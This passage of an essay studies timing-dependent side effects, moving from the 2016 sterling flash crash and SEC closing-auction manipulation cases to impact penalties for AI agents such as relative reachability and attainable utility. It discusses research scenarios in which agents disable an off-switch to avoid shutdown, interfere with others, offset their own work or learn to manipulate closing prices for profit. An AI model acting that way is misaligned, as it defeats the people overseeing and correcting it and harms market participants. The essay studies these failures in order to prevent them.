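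*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018), written by three Bank of England staff members, reconstructs the event from the records of one trading platform. The platform handles between 5 and 10 percent of the direct trade between pounds and dollars, so its records show only part of the market. The paper reports that at 00:06 about £60 million of limit orders were still waiting near the current price. Limit orders are offers to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and they normally absorb a large trade before it can move the price far. At about 00:07:00, sell orders began to exceed buy orders. By 00:07:17 almost nobody on the platform was still offering to buy pounds, and for the next half-minute the price moved in large jumps. The offers came back, vanished again shortly after 00:09, and started to return for good at about 00:09:30.

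Noss and colleagues then estimated how far the pound should have fallen, by applying the usual effect of excess sell orders in past trading to that night's orders. Their model gave a fall of between 1.03 and 2.87 percent. The pound fell 1.8 percent in the first fifteen seconds, which is within that range and consistent with someone selling a large amount. The rest of the fall was far too big for the model to explain.

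The market was therefore much less able to absorb sales than usual. BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) says that the market was more vulnerable because of the hour, when few dealers who specialise in the pound are at work. A passage of the report reproduced on the blog Trading Game adds that the staff on duty elsewhere had less experience with the pound, were allowed to take less risk, and knew less about which trading algorithms suited the conditions. When the price began to fall, some of the firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew. Others may have stopped because trading in sterling futures, which are contracts to exchange pounds at a later date, halted automatically, and they use futures prices as a guide.

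Other traders had to sell because the price was falling. Some had sold options, contracts whose value depends on the exchange rate, and needed to sell pounds to limit their risk. Others had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each sale pushed the price lower and could trigger another.

The pound rarely collapses at seven minutes past midnight, so the hour can't be the whole explanation. It is better understood as raising the damage that a given sale can do, because safeguards are weak then, as they are when a faulty update goes out at 3 a.m. Noss and colleagues say it is difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation, and nobody can rerun the same sales at noon, so we can't attribute the whole gap between the model's 3 percent and the actual 9 percent to timing.

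The people who set off the fall may have made no mistake. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?*, the BIS report did not discuss the conduct of individual banks or traders, and it found little hard data to support errors or abuse but could not rule them out. The BBC's *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says* reported that traders suffered no significant losses.

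A single customer could still have done badly. According to The Independent, the pound fell from $1.26 the day before to as low as $1.15. An agent looking after £1 million for a client might have placed a stop-loss order at $1.24 at noon on a quiet day weeks earlier. In the worst case, the order would have sold the pounds at $1.15, shortly before the price recovered, and the client would have received $90,000 less than the agent had planned for. Market prices determine when a stop-loss order executes, so an agent that checks the clock only when it places the order is checking the wrong time. The agent could limit the order to London business hours, but the client would then have no protection if bad news arrived overnight.

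### The last two seconds of the trading day

In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm, Athena Capital Research in New York. According to the SEC (2014), from June to December 2009 Athena's algorithm placed large numbers of trades in the final two seconds of almost every trading day to move closing prices. Athena agreed to pay $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

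The scheme used the Nasdaq exchange's 4 p.m. auction. Many investors want to trade at exactly the closing price, so they submit special orders for the auction. At 3:50 p.m., Nasdaq announces for each stock whether these orders include more buying or more selling, and by how much. Other traders can then offer to fill the gap. The auction price stays close to the last price in ordinary trading.

Suppose that at 3:50 a company's share price is $20 and there are orders to buy 10,000 more shares than investors want to sell. Athena offers to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It doesn't own them yet, so it has to buy them in the next ten minutes. It buys 4,000 at $20 and leaves the other 6,000 to the last two seconds, when its rush of orders drives the price up to $20.05. It pays $20.03 on average for those 6,000. Athena then sells all 10,000 in the auction at $20.05 and makes $320. The investors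 who buy in the auction pay more than they would have without the rush.

These numbers are invented, but the sequence follows the account of the SEC's order in *Bridging the Week* (2014), a newsletter from the law firm Katten. The real gains per stock may well have been small too, but Athena did this with thousands of stocks. The firm was fairly small, with about $40 million under management (Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014, *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*). Yet in the last seconds of the day it accounted for more than 70 percent of Nasdaq's trading in those stocks. A firm of that size could dominate them for two seconds but hardly for a whole day.

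The close combines two of the ways in which time matters. It is a cut-off, because a trade at 3:59:59 helps set the price for everyone in the auction and a trade a few seconds later does not. There is also little protection, because other traders have almost no time to respond. If Athena had pushed a price up at 11 a.m., someone would probably have noticed that it was too high and sold shares until it fell.

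In 2022 the SEC charged a day trader, Conrad Neil Normann, over a different abuse of the same ten minutes. Normann allegedly placed orders for the New York Stock Exchange's closing auction and cancelled them seconds before the close. According to the SEC (2022), these orders distorted the exchange's announcements about the balance of buying and selling, and so misled the people who relied on them. The harm came from withdrawing orders at the last moment rather than from trading then, as Athena did.

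### Stumbling on a sensitive moment and exploiting one

The agent that restarts the payroll server on a Friday would have chosen another time if it had known, whereas Athena chose the last two seconds because they were sensitive. The formula for timing harm doesn't distinguish between these cases. The difference may not matter much to the people who bear the loss, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to prevent the harm.

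Trading at the close doesn't by itself distinguish Athena from an index fund. The fund trades then because its index uses closing prices, and if Nasdaq moved its closing auction to 5 p.m., both would follow. But the fund wants its orders to leave the price unchanged, because pushing the price up means paying more, while Athena needed its orders to move the price. In an email that the SEC cites, an Athena manager had noticed that the firm's algorithm, called Gravy, had bought only about a quarter of its target for one stock and so had not moved the price. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) quotes the manager's response, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size".

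A designer could test a trading agent by putting it in a simulated market and then switching off the effect of its own orders on prices. An agent that trades in thin markets by accident will do better, because its trades no longer move the price against it, while an agent that has been exploiting the close will do worse. In the example above, the $320 profit disappears. A firm that honestly fills gaps in the auction would keep some profit, because prices tend to rise on their own when there are more buyers than sellers. The test depends on how realistic the simulation is, and it doesn't cover Normann's method, which worked through what other traders believed.

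Most people who sold pounds on 7 October 2016 would pass this test, since sellers lose money when they push the price down. Someone who held a contract that paid out if the pound fell far enough might not. The fund managers whom Carhart and colleagues describe would fail, because they buy more of the shares they already own to raise the price.

Using a date to one's advantage isn't wrong in itself. The client who waits until Wednesday to sell shares saves $10,000 because of the cut-off, and Congress set a lower rate for people who hold their shares longer. Waiting a day also doesn't change anyone else's prices. Selling shares at a loss and buying them back the next morning seems more questionable, and the law takes away the tax advantage of doing so.

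Better information about timing helps prevent side effects only if the agent means no harm. Such an agent can choose another time if it knows when payroll runs or when the currency market is thin, but an exploiting agent can use the same information to decide when to act. While the scheme was running, Athena received an automated alert from Nasdaq about suspicious orders on certain sensitive days. Its chief technology officer forwarded the alert to two managers, telling them to be careful not to "kill the golden goose", and the trading continued.

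The SEC used such emails to show that Athena knew what it was doing, and intent is central to American manipulation law, as Carberry and colleagues explain. An AI agent may leave no comparable evidence. If a firm trains an agent by trial and error and rewards it for profit, the agent could learn to trade in the last two seconds because trades at that time earned more, without anyone at the firm intending it. Mayer Brown advises trading firms to monitor their algorithms and write down the legitimate reasons for a trading pattern, which is harder when nobody chose the pattern.

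A small impact penalty is enough to make an agent wait until evening to restart a server, because it loses very little by waiting. But an agent that profits from moving the closing price is rewarded for the disturbance itself, so the penalty has to be larger than the profit to deter it.

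## What the penalty can see and what it counts as a loss

An impact penalty makes an agent wait only if the penalty is higher at the bad time than at the good one. A real tax office or payroll has too many parts for us to check this by hand, so we can use a small made-up process instead.

### A ledger that goes offline for two steps

A company asks an agent to migrate its ledger, the record of its accounts, to a new server. The process has seven steps, numbered 0 to 6. The agent can start the migration at any step, but only once, and can't undo it. The ledger is offline during the step when the migration starts and the step after. At step 4 a clerk files the company's tax return if the ledger is online. If it is offline, the company misses the deadline, and nobody can file the return later.

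A migration that starts at step 2 takes up steps 2 and 3, so the ledger is back online for the clerk's filing at step 4. A start at step 3 or 4 keeps the ledger offline at step 4 and blocks the filing. From step 5 onwards the clerk has already filed, so a migration does no harm. If a missed filing does harm L and waiting does none, the timing harm is L for a start at step 3 or 4 and zero for a start at any other step.

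### Five steps that look the same

Suppose the state records only whether the ledger is online, whether the agent has migrated it, and whether the clerk has filed the return. If the agent hasn't acted yet, the state is the same at every step from 0 to 4, with the ledger online and neither the migration nor the filing done. A penalty that depends only on the state and the action must therefore have the same value for a given action at all five steps, whichever deviation measure it uses.

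If the agent estimates the penalty from experience and has started migrations equally often at each of these steps, three in five cost nothing and two in five cost L. The estimate is then:

(0 + 0 + 0 + L + L) / 5 = 0.4L

This is 0.4L too high at steps 0 to 2 and 0.6L too low at steps 3 and 4.

Suppose the migration earns 10, the penalty equals the estimated loss, and the company wants the migration immediately or not at all. If L is 20, the penalty is 8, and the agent migrates even at step 3. If L is 30, the penalty is 12, and the agent refuses even at step 0. Changing λ only replaces one mistake with the other.

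If the agent is allowed to wait, it can avoid the problem by holding off until the clerk has filed. The state then changes, and the penalty falls to zero. Waiting delays the migration by up to five steps, and it works only because the state shows that the deadline has passed. With a monthly return, the state would go back to "not filed" at the start of each month, and the agent could migrate safely only between the filing and the reset.

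The figure of 0.4 also depends on the agent's habits. If an agent starts the migration with a probability of one half at each step, only 3 in 31 of the migrations it starts at steps 0 to 4 begin at step 3 or 4, so its estimate is about 0.1L. Starting at step 3 is as harmful as before, but the penalty is smaller because the agent usually starts early.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, know this problem from tasks with a time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent that can't observe how much time is left can't distinguish a situation with one step remaining from the same situation with a hundred. So it receives conflicting evidence about what the situation is worth and learns "an inaccurate average".

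The paper's simplest example is the Last Moment problem. At each step the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump leads into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step, so the agent should jump only at the last step. An agent without a clock can't learn this, so its best policy is never to jump. An agent with a clock can learn to stay until the last step and then jump. The ledger process is roughly the reverse, since most moments are safe and two are not.

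Pardo and colleagues also tested 19 simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop, and found that telling the agent how much time remained improved performance on many of them. The hopping robot learned to throw itself forward and fall just as time ran out, which added a little distance. An agent that knows the remaining time can therefore learn when damage no longer lowers its reward. This behaviour is right if nothing after the time limit matters, but it would be a bad side effect if someone needed the robot afterwards.

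The clock in these experiments counts down to the end of the task, so it already gives the agent the deadline. An ordinary clock gives only the current step, and knowing that it is at step 3 helps the agent only if it also has a model of the process that includes the clerk filing at step 4.

### Relative reachability with a clock

If the state includes the step number, a migration at step 2 and one at step 3 are different inputs, so the penalty can differ between them. The main deviation measures compare what could still happen after the action with what could still happen after a no-op at the same moment. Using the same moment matters when the state includes a clock. An agent can never return to an earlier step, so a penalty for being unable to return to the starting state would be at its maximum whatever the agent did. The clock shows the same time after the action as after the no-op, so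 it adds nothing to the difference.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how many states an action puts out of reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is:

R(x; y) = max E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all policies the agent could follow. The discount factor γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable. In the undiscounted version γᵣ is 1, and R is simply the highest probability of ever getting to y. If nothing in the process is random, R is 1 when the agent can reach y and 0 when it can't. The penalty is then:

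d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, b is the state after the no-op, and the sum runs over all |S| states y. Each term is the larger of the difference and zero, so only losses count, and an agent can't make up for closing one option by opening another.

Let y be an outcome in which the process ends with the return filed. At step 2, y is reachable whether the agent migrates or does nothing, so there is no loss. At step 3, y is reachable after a no-op but not after a migration, because the ledger will be offline when the clerk needs it. The difference in reachability is 1, and it appears as soon as the migration starts, one step before the clerk would have filed. The agent does not need to be told that step 3 is dangerous, but its model of the clerk must be correct.

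If the measure covered just two outcomes, "the return is filed" and "the ledger is migrated", the penalty would be 0 at steps 0 to 2, 0.5 at steps 3 and 4, and 0 at step 5. With a reward of 10 for the migration, any λ above 20 would stop the agent from migrating the ledger at the two dangerous steps but not at the others.

### Equal weights

The formula doesn't average over two outcomes that somebody has picked out, however. It averages over every state and gives each the same weight. We can distinguish states by the step number, by whether the migration is still to come, under way or finished, and by whether the clerk has filed. Counting from the start of step 0 to the end of step 6, the process then has 24 possible states, and the undiscounted penalty looks like this:

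| Migration starts at step | Tax return | States lost, out of 24 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | filed | 16 | 0.67 |
| 1 | filed | 14 | 0.58 |
| 2 | filed | 12 | 0.50 |
| 3 | missed | 8 | 0.33 |
| 4 | missed | 6 | 0.25 |
| 5 | filed | 3 | 0.13 |

The harmless start at step 2 has a higher penalty than the harmful start at step 3, and no value of λ can reverse that. An agent that had to choose between the two would choose step 3.

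The order comes out wrong because the migration is permanent. Starting early rules out every later state in which the ledger is still on the old server, and each of those moments counts as a separate state because the clock reads differently. Starting at step 2 loses 12 states, and the agent is penalized for all of them, including four in which the company has missed its tax deadline.

If all states have equal weight, a missed return counts for no more than any other permanent change, such as a log entry of somebody opening a file. Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback.

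Weights bring back some of the work a general penalty was meant to save, because somebody has to think of the tax return. But a weight is easier to maintain than a list of forbidden actions and dates. Once "the return is filed" has a large weight, the penalty covers anything that could stop the clerk from filing, including a restart or a changed password, and the model of the process determines when each is dangerous. If the tax office moves the deadline, only the model has to change.

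### Attainable utility and future tasks

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal that the agent doesn't have but might be given. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for that goal. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty and the agent's resulting reward are:

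penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and it keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. An agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not penalise it.

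Suppose the ledger agent has two auxiliary goals and no discounting. One pays 1 at the end if the clerk has filed the return, and the other pays 1 for every step the ledger is online. Migrating costs two steps online whether the agent starts at step 2, 3 or 5, and at step 3 it also costs the filing. The table gives the penalty divided by the scale, first with these rewards and then with a reward of 10 for the filing:

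| Migration starts at step | Filing pays 1 | Filing pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (harmless) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| 3 (return missed) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| 5 (harmless) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

With small rewards, the harmless start at step 5 gets the highest penalty, because two steps offline use up all the remaining time. A reward of 10 for the filing ranks the three steps correctly. The size of an auxiliary reward therefore has the same effect as a weight on a state, and someone has to choose it.

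Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, begin with the reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same surroundings. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it afterwards. They give the agent an extra reward for the tasks it could still complete:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

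F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps task i would take from state s. The factor β sets how much future tasks matter compared with the current one, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

On its own, this reward could lead an agent to take food away from someone who is about to eat it, in case a later task involves the food. The full version therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the current task began. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have completed it, so Nᵢ(s) becomes the larger of their two step counts. Tasks that the reference agent couldn't complete no longer affect what the real agent does. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

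For the ledger, "get the return filed" is a future task that the reference agent can complete and an agent that migrated at step 3 can't. The paper draws future tasks uniformly from all possible states, so the problem with equal weights remains. Still, thinking in terms of tasks suggests a source of better weights, since many companies have a list of recurring jobs, such as filing returns and paying staff, that a designer could use for F.

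### What the state leaves out

All three measures fail if the state doesn't record whether the clerk has filed. A missed return and a filed one then lead to the same state, so no state becomes unreachable and no auxiliary reward can depend on the filing. Adding a clock doesn't help. In practice, the state could easily omit the filing, because the confirmation may exist only on the tax office's website, which the agent has no reason to open while it is moving a ledger.

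*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) treats this as a general limit on impact measures, because these measures rely on states the agent can observe, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can observe completely.

A designer could ask a language model to write the model of the process. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* with five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. For nine simple games, 134 of the 135 generated models passed a check for internal errors, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version. Most of the errors were additions, such as bid sizes that the rules didn't allow. In open-ended situations, four of the five language models mostly left things out, covering only 21 to 38 percent of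 the expected structure.

The study didn't test what an agent would do with these models. But, as Djaffal and colleagues observe, reachability is a property of the model, not the real situation, so leaving something out of the model changes the penalty. If a model of the ledger process left out the clerk, the penalty would give the lost filing no weight. Their comparison for the games might not catch that omission, because it follows each model for only three steps from the start. The clerk doesn't act until step 4, so a ledger model without the clerk could still get a perfect score.

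The measures also don't count breaking a rule as a loss when nothing else goes wrong. Suppose the company declares a freeze for steps 0 and 1, and the agent starts the migration at step 1 anyway. The clerk still files the return, and the agent can reach the same outcomes as if it had waited until step 2. If the measure covers only the filing and the migration, the penalty is zero.

A designer could add a permanent record to the state of whether anyone has broken the freeze. Migrating at step 1 would then make every state without a breach unreachable, and the penalty would register that loss. But the designer would have to write the dates of the freeze into the model, and could just as well penalise the breach directly.

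*RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents by rewarding the outcome and separately penalising violations of rules that don't affect the outcome, such as checking a precondition before acting or reading a record before changing it. In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules. With the penalty, nearly all runs were free of violations, and success remained high. This method would suit a change freeze, since a program can check whether a change was made during the freeze.

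### The experiments with attainable utility

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing. It earned 1 for completing its task, and its final score dropped by 2 if it caused the side effect, but the agent was not told about this deduction. The standard setting used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1. The discount factor was 0.996 and λ was 0.67.

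| World | Side effect to avoid | Agent without a penalty | AUP agent | What shows the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | pushing a crate into a corner | caused it | avoided it | nothing |
| Damage | bumping into a pacing person | caused it | avoided it | the person's position |
| Correction | disabling an off-switch | caused it | avoided it | a warning light |
| Offset | rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | avoided it | avoided it | the vase's position |
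| Interference | stopping a pallet on its way to a person | avoided it | avoided it | the pallet's position |

The AUP agent in this table planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version that learned without a model failed in Correction because it compared only the next step and so missed most of the effect of the shutdown that followed.

The random auxiliary goals had nothing to do with crates or people, but as few as five made the agent careful. Turner and colleagues conclude that very different goals tend to depend on the same options.

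The value of λ had an upper limit. Reaching the goal ends the run, and the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterwards, so the penalty equals the whole scale. The agent's reward for finishing is then 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

None of the five worlds had a calendar. A run lasted at most 20 steps, and the agents didn't observe the step number. Timing matters in some of these worlds, since walking into a square is harmless until the pacing person gets there, but the agent can work this out from the person's position. The Correction world comes closest to having a clock, because a yellow light comes on one step before the shutdown. Tax deadlines have no such signal, though a light that was on at steps 3 and 4 would solve the ledger problem just as well as a step number.

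*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later applied the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. With just one random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its task and avoided many side effects. This makes AUP more practical but doesn't help with the ledger. Random goals give the tax return no special importance, and migrating early leaves fewer choices open, so AUP would probably penalize it more than migrating late, as relative reachability does.

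### When the agent learns its objective late

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a delay in when the agent learns its own objective, which is easy to mistake for a delayed effect. The agent starts work knowing only a range of objectives that a person might have, and the person reveals the true one at some later step. Turner et al. prove that the best behaviour until then balances the agent's average expected reward over the possible objectives against its ability to pursue whichever one turns out to be true.

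If the person reveals the objective with the same probability p at every step, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with this reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*_R(s)]

Both averages are over the possible objectives R, and V*_R(s) is the most the assistant could still achieve for objective R from state s. The discount factor becomes (1 − p)γ. This helps explain what λ stands for in an impact penalty. The sooner the agent expects a correction, the more it should value keeping its options open.

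With a constant p, the expected wait for the correction is as long after ten steps of waiting as it was at the start, so the assistant needs no clock to anticipate it. A tax deadline is closer at step 3 than at step 0, but the theorem can still cover the ledger if the state includes the step number. Suppose the agent might learn at step 4, just before the clerk starts work, that the company cares about the return. If the agent migrated at step 3, it can no longer do anything about the return, but if it waited, it can.

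In their experiment, Turner and colleagues revealed the true objective at step 10 of 20. They drew 1,000 random objectives and compared an AUP agent with one that had no penalty. AUP scored higher for 780 of them in Options, but for only 493 in Damage, where the median difference was close to zero. They say they don't know why the results differ between the two worlds. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When they reversed that objective, AUP's caution put it behind by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage.

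These results support the idea that AUP keeps options open for a later correction. The experiments don't test whether an agent can identify which options are about to expire, because every correction came at the same step and neither world had a deadline like the clerk's.

### Penalties for language-model agents

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked at the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, for example by running them with simulated tools. Some systems check each action before it runs and block those that are hard to reverse. Such a check could stop the migration, but it would stop it at step 0 as well as at step 3 unless it took the date into account.

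The rewards used in training often ignore side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined the automatic checks in two benchmarks for software agents. Researchers also use these checks as training rewards. The checks reliably confirmed that the agent had made the requested change, but not that it had left everything else unchanged. One check accepted a run that sent the same payment request twice.

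*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a trial of an explicit penalty on agents that do each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favours, down from 77.5 percent. The penalty applies to a kind of harm the designers had already identified, so it is closer to a negative reward for breaking the vase than to a general measure like AUP.

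*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) stays closer to AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other AI models acting as overseers. The penalty adds up how much each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default. In a text adventure, a version with a target of 10 percent reduced the share of steps with ethical violations from 21.5 percent to 10.9 percent. It also lowered the game score from 54 to 49.

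An overseer that knew the filing date could score a migration differently at steps 2 and 3, which would make this method more flexible than a fixed set of random goals. The method also raises λ after a harmful step and lowers it slightly after each harmless one. In the ledger process, this adjustment would work against the agent, because λ would fall during the harmless steps before the deadline and rise only after the company had missed it.

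## What the penalty compares with: doing nothing, now and later

In the ledger process, an action's penalty came from comparing it with a single no-op at the same moment. Designers have also compared the actual world with the world as it was when the agent started, and with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. If an agent migrates the ledger at step 3 and so stops the clerk from filing the tax return, the choice of baseline determines whether the agent is penalized for the missed return, for the mere passage of time, or not at all.

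### The world at the start

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues pair it with a simple deviation measure, unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the present state. If the state includes a clock, the agent can never return to its starting state, so the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does and doesn't affect its choice.

Relative reachability does only a little better. All 24 states of the ledger process are reachable at the start of step 0, but by the end of step 6 only the state the process is in remains reachable, whatever the agent did. Before then, the penalty does depend on the agent's actions. At the start of step 4, an agent that has done nothing can no longer reach 14 of the states, and one that began the migration at step 3 can no longer reach 20, but most of that loss comes from the passage of time. As Turner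 and colleagues put it, this baseline can penalise the moving hands of a clock.

Removing the clock makes things worse. The undiscounted unreachability penalty then stays at 0 until the clerk files the return and at 1 from then on, because nobody can unfile it. An agent able to lock the clerk's account at step 4 and unlock it at step 5 could leave the world looking exactly as it did at the start and incur no penalty. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to make the company miss its deadline. Researchers call this interference, meaning that an agent prevents a change that it had no part in and that its task doesn't require it to prevent.

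### The world in which the agent never acted

With the inaction baseline, the penalty compares the actual state with the state the process would have reached at the same step if the agent had taken only no-ops from the start. The clerk files in the no-op run too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. If the agent migrates at step 3, the two runs differ from the end of step 4 onwards, because only the no-op run has a filed return. An agent that plans ahead takes those later penalties into account when it chooses at step 3. To compare the runs at the same step, it needs to know how many steps have passed, so the state includes a clock.

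The weakness of this baseline is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose the agent could also move the ledger back to the old server. If the agent had never acted, the ledger would still be on that server, so the agent has a reason to migrate it, collect the reward and then move it back. The company would go through two interruptions and still have its ledger on the old server, and the second interruption might fall on the filing date.

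Some offsetting is welcome, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should also close it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that reversing changes from long ago is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if an accounts agent that has worked for a year had never acted, a year of invoices would be unpaid, and nobody wants the agent to move back towards that.

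### The world without the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove offsetting. It starts from the state just before the agent's latest action and replaces that action with a no-op. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it, so the agent can't reduce it later by undoing its work. Researchers still use this baseline for much the same reasons; *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) is one example.

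Comparing outcomes after only one step misses delayed effects. If the agent migrates at step 3, the return is unfiled at the end of that step, but it would also be unfiled after a no-op. The difference appears only at the end of step 4. By then the stepwise baseline starts from the state after step 3, where the ledger is already offline, so doing nothing also leads to a missed return.

A rollout fixes this by simulating further steps in both worlds. The usual version compares the action followed by k no-ops with k + 1 no-ops, as Krakovna describes in the discussion below *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a post about agents that build other agents. For the migration at step 3, this comparison shows no difference in the filing when k = 0, but it shows the missed return when k = 1.

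Relative reachability registered the missed return without a rollout because nobody could bring the ledger back online in time. It does less well when the agent could still repair the damage. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole and the agent may still be able to save it, so few options are lost. A rollout in which the agent does nothing more shows the vase breaking.

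Turner and colleagues give a similar numerical example. An agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the calculation assumes the agent will disable the switch next. The penalty is therefore 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. If both rollouts continue with no-ops, the penalty reflects this difference, because one agent stays on and the other shuts down.

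Lindner and colleagues object that rollouts made of no-ops don't let the agent finish what it started. In their example, the agent can jump but can't plan its landing. Such rollouts can also hide the effect of timing. Suppose the migration needs one command to take the ledger offline and another to bring it back. After the first command, the rollout contains only no-ops, so the ledger stays offline and the clerk misses the deadline even if the agent began at step 0. The rollout includes the missed return for every starting step up to the deadline, so the agent can't tell a safe start from a harmful one. Lindner and colleagues suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's own policy instead, so that it includes the second command.

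### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in four gridworlds. They combined each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, with and without discounting where possible, and counted either all changes or only losses. This gave eight versions of the penalty for each baseline. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. For every combination, they tried penalty scales from 0.1 to 300, kept the best one, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

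| World | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Never acted | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | taking a dish off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it | relative reachability and attainable utility | no version | no version |
| Vase | saving a vase from the belt, then putting it back | no version | 5 of 8 versions, and 1 some of the time | no version |
| Box | pushing a box into a corner for good | unreachability | unreachability | unreachability |
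| Off-switch | disabling the switch | no version | 3 of 8 versions, which counted only losses | not tested |

The cells show which penalties led to the unwanted behaviour. In Sushi, that behaviour is interfering with the diner, and in Vase, it is the agent offsetting its own rescue. The Box world mainly tests the deviation measure, because unreachability gives every irreversible move the maximum penalty, however much damage the move does.

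The Sushi world is the most similar to the ledger. The belt moves one square after every action, so the position of the dish tracks time, and the agent can never return to the starting state. The unreachability penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 throughout. The agent left the dish alone, but only because the penalty gave it no guidance. An agent with no penalty also left the dish alone most of the time.

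The failures are more informative than the successes because the researchers kept the best scale for each penalty, and no scale they tried stopped the interference or the offsetting. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the baseline of AUP. The agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state, and it saved a vase and then put it back on the belt when the baseline was inaction.

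In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the Sushi world again to test their reward for future tasks. The agent took the dish off the belt in every episode without a baseline and in none with the inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other worlds, which suggests that it mainly prevents interference.

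The effects in these worlds follow within a few steps of the action. An institutional deadline may be months away, and the experiments don't show whether a penalty would still have any influence over a delay that long.

### Ninety days at 0.99 per step

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later moment, step 9 in their experiments, and so miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use every future step but give later ones less weight. For something of value V, such as the reachability of a filed return, the rollout value of a state is:

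RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. If the action causes a permanent loss that first appears after k steps, the weights from that step onwards add up to γᵏ.

Consider the supplier from the bankruptcy example, who has to return a payment 90 days later and loses $72,000. With γ = 0.99, the weight of this loss depends on how long a step is:

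| Length of a step | Steps in 90 days | Weight of the loss | $72,000 counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| one day | 90 | 0.40 | about $29,000 |
| one hour | 2,160 | 0.0000000004 | about 0.003 cents |

The payment and the bankruptcy are the same as before, but a designer who lets the agent act every hour instead of every day, without changing γ, has in effect removed the loss from the penalty. Keeping the loss's weight the same would require raising γ to about 0.99958.

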